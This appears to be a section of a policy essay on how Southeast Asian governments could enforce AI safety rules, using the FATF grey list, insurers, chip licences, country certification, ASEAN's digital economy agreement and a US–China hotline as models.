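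The latest promises are looser still. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". The Paris Call sets no deadlines or common risk limits, so it will be hard to say that a signatory has broken it.

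### How the Financial Action Task Force works

The G7 governments founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989. Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore are the only ASEAN countries among its roughly 40 members. The other ASEAN countries belong to a regional partner, the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering, which uses the same standards.

Officials from other governments, such as bank supervisors and prosecutors, carry out the reviews. They compare a country's laws with the FATF's 40 recommendations and visit for about two weeks to judge whether the laws work in practice. The FATF or its regional partner then publishes the reviewers' report. A country that does badly normally has at least a year to improve. If it improves too little, the FATF agrees an action plan with its government and adds the country to a list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", usually called the grey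 list.

FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) shows how a country gets off the list. Algeria made a high-level political commitment to reform in October 2024, and in February 2026 the FATF provisionally found that it had substantially completed its plan. Reviewers normally then visit to check that the reforms are real and likely to last. According to ANI's *FATF Updates High-Risk Jurisdictions List* (2026), Algeria left the list in June, 20 months after making its commitment.

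The FATF also has a blacklist for the most serious cases. It asks governments to make their banks examine dealings with a blacklisted country more closely or, in the worst cases, to impose countermeasures such as limits on financial business.

The FATF decides by consensus, but it can reach consensus more easily than ASEAN. Most of the countries it lists are not members, so they have no say in the decision. A single member's objection may not be enough to block a listing. According to press reports, China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey opposed listing Pakistan in February 2018, but Turkey could not block the decision alone after the other two gave way. The FATF has listed some of its own members, including Iceland, Turkey and South Africa. Under ASEAN's rules, by contrast, a list of countries with poor AI security would need the consent of every country on it.

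Banks apply most of the pressure. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that the US Treasury's financial crimes unit tells American financial institutions to consider the FATF's position on listed countries when they review their policies. Banks take this seriously because their regulators can punish them. HSBC, for example, paid the US authorities $1.9 billion in 2012 over money-laundering failures. So a bank may ask customers in a listed country for more documents, delay their payments, or close accounts that earn too little to justify the extra work. The FATF's recommendations, which are voluntary for governments, work largely through national laws that bind banks.

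### What a listing costs

Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold made the best-known estimate in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper. They studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, using machine learning to help separate the effect of a listing from other influences on investment. They found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of annual output after a country was put on the grey list.

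This effect is very large, and the estimate is probably too high for some countries. When the Philippines joined the list in June 2021, 7.6% of its output was about $30 billion. That is more than twice the foreign direct investment it received that year, although capital inflows also include bank loans and purchases of shares and bonds.

Other studies have found smaller effects. A 2016 paper by Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki used SWIFT data and found that listed countries received up to 10% fewer cross-border payments, with no change in the number they sent. A 2017 study by Olga Balakina and colleagues found no clear average effect of blacklisting on international bank flows. The damage seems to depend on the country and on how much investors want to invest there.

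Governments may also respond to the prospect of damage alone. The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that countries on the FATF's lists were quicker than others to pass adequate laws against financing terrorism.

### Four Southeast Asian countries

| Country | Listing | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Philippines | Grey list from June 2021 | Off the list since February 2025 |
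| Vietnam | Grey list from June 2023 | Still listed, with a warning to speed up |
| Laos | Grey list from February 2025 | Still listed |
| Myanmar | Grey list from February 2020, blacklist from October 2022 | Still on the blacklist |

The threat of being listed by the FATF led the Philippines to pass laws quickly, but it took an international scandal to overcome the casino industry's resistance. The country passed its first anti-money-laundering law on 29 September 2001, one day before an FATF deadline for countermeasures. In 2013 its congress left casinos out of a revised law, and three years later hackers used that gap to launder money they had stolen from Bangladesh's central bank. Congress brought casinos under the law in 2017. The FATF action plan of 2021 then required the government to supervise the agents who bring wealthy gamblers to casinos.

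Vietnam has been slower. The deadlines for ten items in its action plan had all passed by May 2025, according to 蕃新聞's *FATF啟動虛擬資產重點審查 2027年6月起公布結果、灰名單減至18國* (2026). According to The Star's *Vietnam remains on FATF 'grey list' of increased monitoring for financial crimes* (2026), the FATF warned Vietnam on 30 October 2026 that it was moving too slowly, and will consider further steps if there is no real improvement by February 2027.

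Vietnam may be able to wait. Foreign companies invested a record of about $25 billion there in 2024, the country's first full year on the grey list. They might have invested even more without the listing, but its government is unlikely to panic while investment is at a record high.

Laos was still on FATF's June 2026 list and was not among the four countries FATF removed in October. It can offer a cautious bank far fewer alternatives than Vietnam can.

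The FATF can also let its deadlines slip, as it has with Myanmar. It warned that it would consider countermeasures if Myanmar made no further progress by February 2026, according to a notice from Hong Kong's Security Bureau (2025). The deadline is now February 2027, and banks still only have to apply closer checks. Japan wants Myanmar taken off the blacklist to make business there easier, according to AsiaOne's *Japan pushes to remove Myanmar from global financial watchdog's blacklist* (2026). The request may have some merit, but better policing of dirty money did not prompt it.

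### Objections to the FATF's methods

Countries often pass the required laws without putting them into practice effectively. The FATF's 2022 review found that 76% of countries had adequate laws and rules, up from 36% in 2012. But 97% of the 120 countries it had assessed scored low or moderate on preventing criminals from using banks and other businesses. Cambodia, for example, left the grey list in February 2023 while scam compounds were operating there on a large scale. In May 2025 the US Treasury named a Cambodian financial group, Huione, as a primary money-laundering concern.

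An experiment suggests that a country's reputation can also be misleading. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and emailed more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries, asking for help setting up untraceable companies. Nearly half of the replies included no request for proper identification. Firms in tax havens, which the FATF had long pressured, followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States.

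Listing also hurts people who have not laundered money. If banks withdraw from a poor country, migrants pay more to send money home and charities struggle to pay their staff. The FATF tells governments to protect humanitarian aid and legitimate trade with Myanmar, but a bank may find it cheaper to refuse all business there than to check each payment. In October 2024, the FATF changed its selection rules to focus on richer countries and those with large financial sectors. It now normally gives the poorest countries two years to improve before it considers listing them.

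A government eager to leave the grey list may also abuse its new powers. Human Rights Watch accused Philippine officials of bringing baseless terrorist-financing cases against activists and charities while the country was trying to get off the list.

The rules also constrain powerful members less. Reviewers gave the United States the lowest possible grade in 2016 for its rules on identifying the owners of companies, but the FATF never listed it. The US later passed a law to fix the problem, then stopped enforcing it against American companies in March 2025. This objection is especially serious for AI, because the countries with the most influence over any international standard would also be home to nearly all frontier developers.

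Even so, the FATF has led Southeast Asian governments to change more laws than ASEAN's AI guides have. There is good evidence that being listed by the FATF makes governments pass laws, but much weaker evidence that it reduces crime. A similar scheme for AI would therefore have to inspect data centres and test emergency plans, because a new law on model security would not prevent theft if nobody applied it.

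### Who could play the banks' part

Banks made the FATF effective because every country needs them, they can refuse business, and they have their own reasons to care about its list. Several groups could do the same for AI rules, though none meets all three conditions.

| Who could refuse | Whom they could refuse | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers and the governments that license exports | Data centres and developers | Washington largely decides, and its present rule concerns who uses the chips |
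| Cloud companies | Developers and users without enough chips of their own | Several of the largest also build frontier models or invest in companies that do |
| Insurers | Data centres, hospitals and other businesses | They may exclude AI from their policies instead of inspecting it |
| Public buyers | Developers that want government contracts | Small countries spend little, and open-weight models are free |
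| Authorities that approve buildings and power supplies | New data centres | The developer can build in a neighbouring country |

Access to chips is the strongest of these. A country that lost it could not host new frontier models for long, just as a country without foreign banks could not trade normally. But the United States would have to make safety a condition of its licences, and other governments would need to trust it not to use safety as an excuse to favour American companies.

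Permits are the most practical choice for Southeast Asia itself. The Indonesian think tank CSIS cites a projection that power demand from data centres in ASEAN's six largest economies will rise from 2.6 gigawatts in 2025 to 10.7 in 2035. If that is roughly right, about three-quarters of the 2035 demand will come from facilities and extensions that did not exist in 2025. Governments can attach security conditions to the permits for many of these before construction starts.

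Insurers are less promising, although they have once helped push governments in the region to act. In June 2005 a committee of London insurers added the Malacca Strait to its list of dangerous waters because of piracy, which allowed insurers to charge ships more. Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore objected, but they also expanded the joint patrols they had begun in 2004 and added surveillance flights in September 2005. The committee took the strait off the list in August 2006. Reported attacks there fell from 38 in 2004 to 11 in 2006.

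Insurers were only partly responsible for the fall in piracy. The tsunami of December 2004 devastated the coast of Aceh, where some of the pirates lived, and a peace agreement ended the war there in 2005. Insurers also had records of years of attacks to use in calculating premiums. They have no such record for AI catastrophes, and the losses from a severe one could exceed what they could pay. They are better placed to make a hospital fix known flaws in its network than to decide whether a developer should train a model.

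### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, adapts the FATF's approach for AI. It proposes that governments supervise the AI developers on their own territory, and that an International AI Organization certify governments whose oversight meets international standards.

Other governments would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries specialised chips. A country might have to apply both bans to be certified itself. Like the trade limits in the Montreal Protocol, these bans would make staying outside more expensive as more countries joined.

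Thailand had a similar experience in aviation. Inspectors from the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, found serious weaknesses in how Thailand licensed its airlines. The agency published a red flag against the country in June 2015, after Japan and South Korea had already stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. Thailand created a new regulator and re-examined its airlines, and the agency removed the flag in October 2017. Thailand had reason to act quickly because its economy depends on tourists who arrive by air.

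The case for certifying countries is that governments can inspect sites and punish companies, which an international body can't easily do. Officials would also have a manageable number of governments to assess, instead of every AI project in the world. But an import ban would be hard to apply. A customs officer in Rotterdam can inspect a refrigerator for banned chemicals, but can't tell whether its designer used an uncertified AI model. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so it wouldn't restrict the models an army could train.

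Which jurisdictions need to take part depends on how much of a developer's business they control. Suppose that meeting the standard costs a developer $300 million a year, and that the developer earns annual profits of $50 million from ASEAN, $100 million from Japan and $600 million from the EU. A threat by ASEAN alone to exclude the developer would fail, and so would a joint threat with Japan, because the developer would lose only $150 million. If the EU joined them, the loss would rise to $750 million, and the developer would be better off meeting the standard.

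For chips, the essential countries are different. American companies design most advanced chips, a Taiwanese company makes them, and a Dutch company makes the machines needed to produce them. ASEAN could require the certificates for data centre permits, but it could not start such a scheme by itself.

The scheme is least convincing for the United States and China. If Laos were uncertified, it would have to reform or go without chips, but few governments would dare to ban American or Chinese goods. Both countries would probably have to join voluntarily, perhaps because each wanted inspectors in the other's laboratories. If they stayed out, certification could still keep dangerous projects out of smaller countries, and the participants would have a working system if the two later decided to join.

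### Going ahead without all eleven

The new digital economy agreement uses the "ASEAN Minus X" approach in Article 21 of the ASEAN Charter, which lets willing members go first in economic matters. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, says that some countries could, for example, ease data flows in particular sectors while others join later (Cepeda, 2026, *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*).

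The agreement is legally binding and covers AI, but its AI provisions appear to require little. ASEAN's *Framework for Negotiating DEFA* (2023) placed AI under "Cooperation on Emerging Topics", which aimed to set up ways for regulators to work together. Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO (2026), found before the text was final that the provisions on emerging technologies create ways to cooperate and share good practice but "lack binding obligations". The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *What ASEAN's New Digital Architecture Means for Canada* adds that negotiators had largely settled the AI provisions by October 2025, well before those on data flows and payments, because they were less sensitive.

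It is less clear whether a member could bring a formal dispute over AI. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada expected the agreement to rely more on coordination and training than on dispute settlement. The World Economic Forum (2025) notes that many digital trade agreements leave out dispute settlement or limit it to selected provisions. The answer may not matter much in practice, because a tribunal could hardly decide that a government had cooperated too little if the agreement set no minimum. Also, no ASEAN member is known to have taken an economic dispute through the association's formal procedure.

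The agreement also covers protection for source code, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (2026), and this binding part could make AI safety harder. Such clauses usually protect companies from theft by stopping governments from demanding their code as a condition of doing business. Unless the exceptions are broad, a developer might cite the clause to keep inspectors away from the software around its model. ASEAN's members should settle how the clause applies to safety tests before a developer raises the question in an emergency.

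Members' ability to add later protocols may be the agreement's most useful feature for AI safety. They could write a protocol on reporting AI incidents or securing data centres and let willing countries begin. An opponent could still object that safety is not an economic commitment, but that objection would be harder to make against a protocol to an agreement that already covers AI and cybersecurity than against a separate safety treaty.

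The agreement also has to take effect first. That is due in May 2027, but a Philippine trade official told BusinessWorld in March 2026 that the text would go through domestic approval in each country and that the Philippines would have to ratify it.

Willing countries can also act outside ASEAN, as Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore did in the Malacca Strait. Singapore already has a separate digital economy agreement with Chile, New Zealand and South Korea. Such a group would not need the consent of other ASEAN members and could invite Japan or Australia to provide money and experts.

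Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore would also be the natural founders of an AI version of the FATF. All three belong to the FATF, so some of their officials have experience of peer review, and together they host a large share of the region's data centres. Each could let experts from the other two inspect its largest sites and publish whether those sites meet a common standard. The three governments could give the results consequences by agreeing to buy AI services only from sites that passed. Malaysia would have the most to lose from a bad report, but its data centres could use a good one to attract cautious customers.

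### The UN and the hotline

Singapore has also taken its case to the UN. In September 2026 its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, called there for common rules and testing standards, and possibly a new international institution, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026). A UN framework could include both the countries that build frontier models and those that only use them, which no ASEAN agreement can do. Small states would also have a say in the standards, so they would have less reason to object that a few rich countries wrote them.

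Such a framework would probably take years and might end up vague. The General Assembly can pass a resolution by majority vote, but resolutions on such subjects are generally not binding, and a treaty would bind only the states that joined it. White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN in September 2025 that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally. China speaks more favorably of a UN role, but might well object if foreign inspectors asked to enter its laboratories.

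A direct line between the US and China could help them respond to some emergencies more quickly. In *A Trump-Xi AI hotline is not governance. ASEAN must build its own*, Phar and Li (2026) argue that an AI hotline between the two superpowers would manage crises between them but would not protect Southeast Asia from the collateral damage.

Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 to prevent a war with each other. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the hotline gave Sweden no right to a warning. Sweden learned of the danger two days later, when workers at one of its own nuclear plants detected radiation. Five months after the accident, governments adopted a convention that requires a state to notify any country that its nuclear accident could affect.

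A US–China hotline could still greatly benefit Southeast Asia. If an AI system attacked an American power grid and the US wrongly blamed China, a quick call could help prevent a war that would badly hurt the region. Southeast Asian governments should want the hotline, and should ask both countries to pass on any warning that concerns the region. Both countries could agree to this more easily if the Regional CERT ran a 24-hour contact point.

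### Who could block each option

| Option | Preventing dangerous acts | Passing on warnings | Responding in an emergency | Revising rules | Who could block or cripple it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company pledges | Weak | Possible among signatories | Weak | Quick, but a company can also loosen its own rules | Any major developer that stays out |
| Peer review by a few ASEAN members | Fair for guarding weights in data centres | Good, if reporting is part of the review | Fair, if reviewers test emergency plans | Good, because reviews recur | Malaysia, as the largest host |
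| Certification of countries | Potentially strong | Good, if certification requires it | Weak without a separate plan | Depends on how the new body votes | The United States or China |
| Protocol to ASEAN's digital agreement | Weak to fair | Good | Fair | Slow if every change needs consensus | Any ASEAN member |
| UN framework | Potentially strong, but late | Potentially good | Uncertain | Probably slow | The United States or China |
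| US–China hotline | Weak | Good between the two, uncertain for others | Useful if it can reach the developers | It sets no rules | The United States or China |

The options that could do the most to prevent a dangerous release need the consent of the US or Chinese government. Southeast Asian governments can begin the peer reviews on their own, but the reviews would do little about a model that a developer trains and releases outside the region.

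If Malaysia stayed out of the peer reviews, Indonesia and Singapore could still review each other, but a thief could try to steal model weights from data centres in Johor instead. To persuade Malaysia to join, its neighbours could offer to share the cost of inspections or to recognise one security certificate in place of three. The United States could help by granting chip licences more quickly to data centres that pass. It could also undo the arrangement by telling American operators not to admit foreign inspectors, so the three governments would be wise to consult Washington before they publish a standard.
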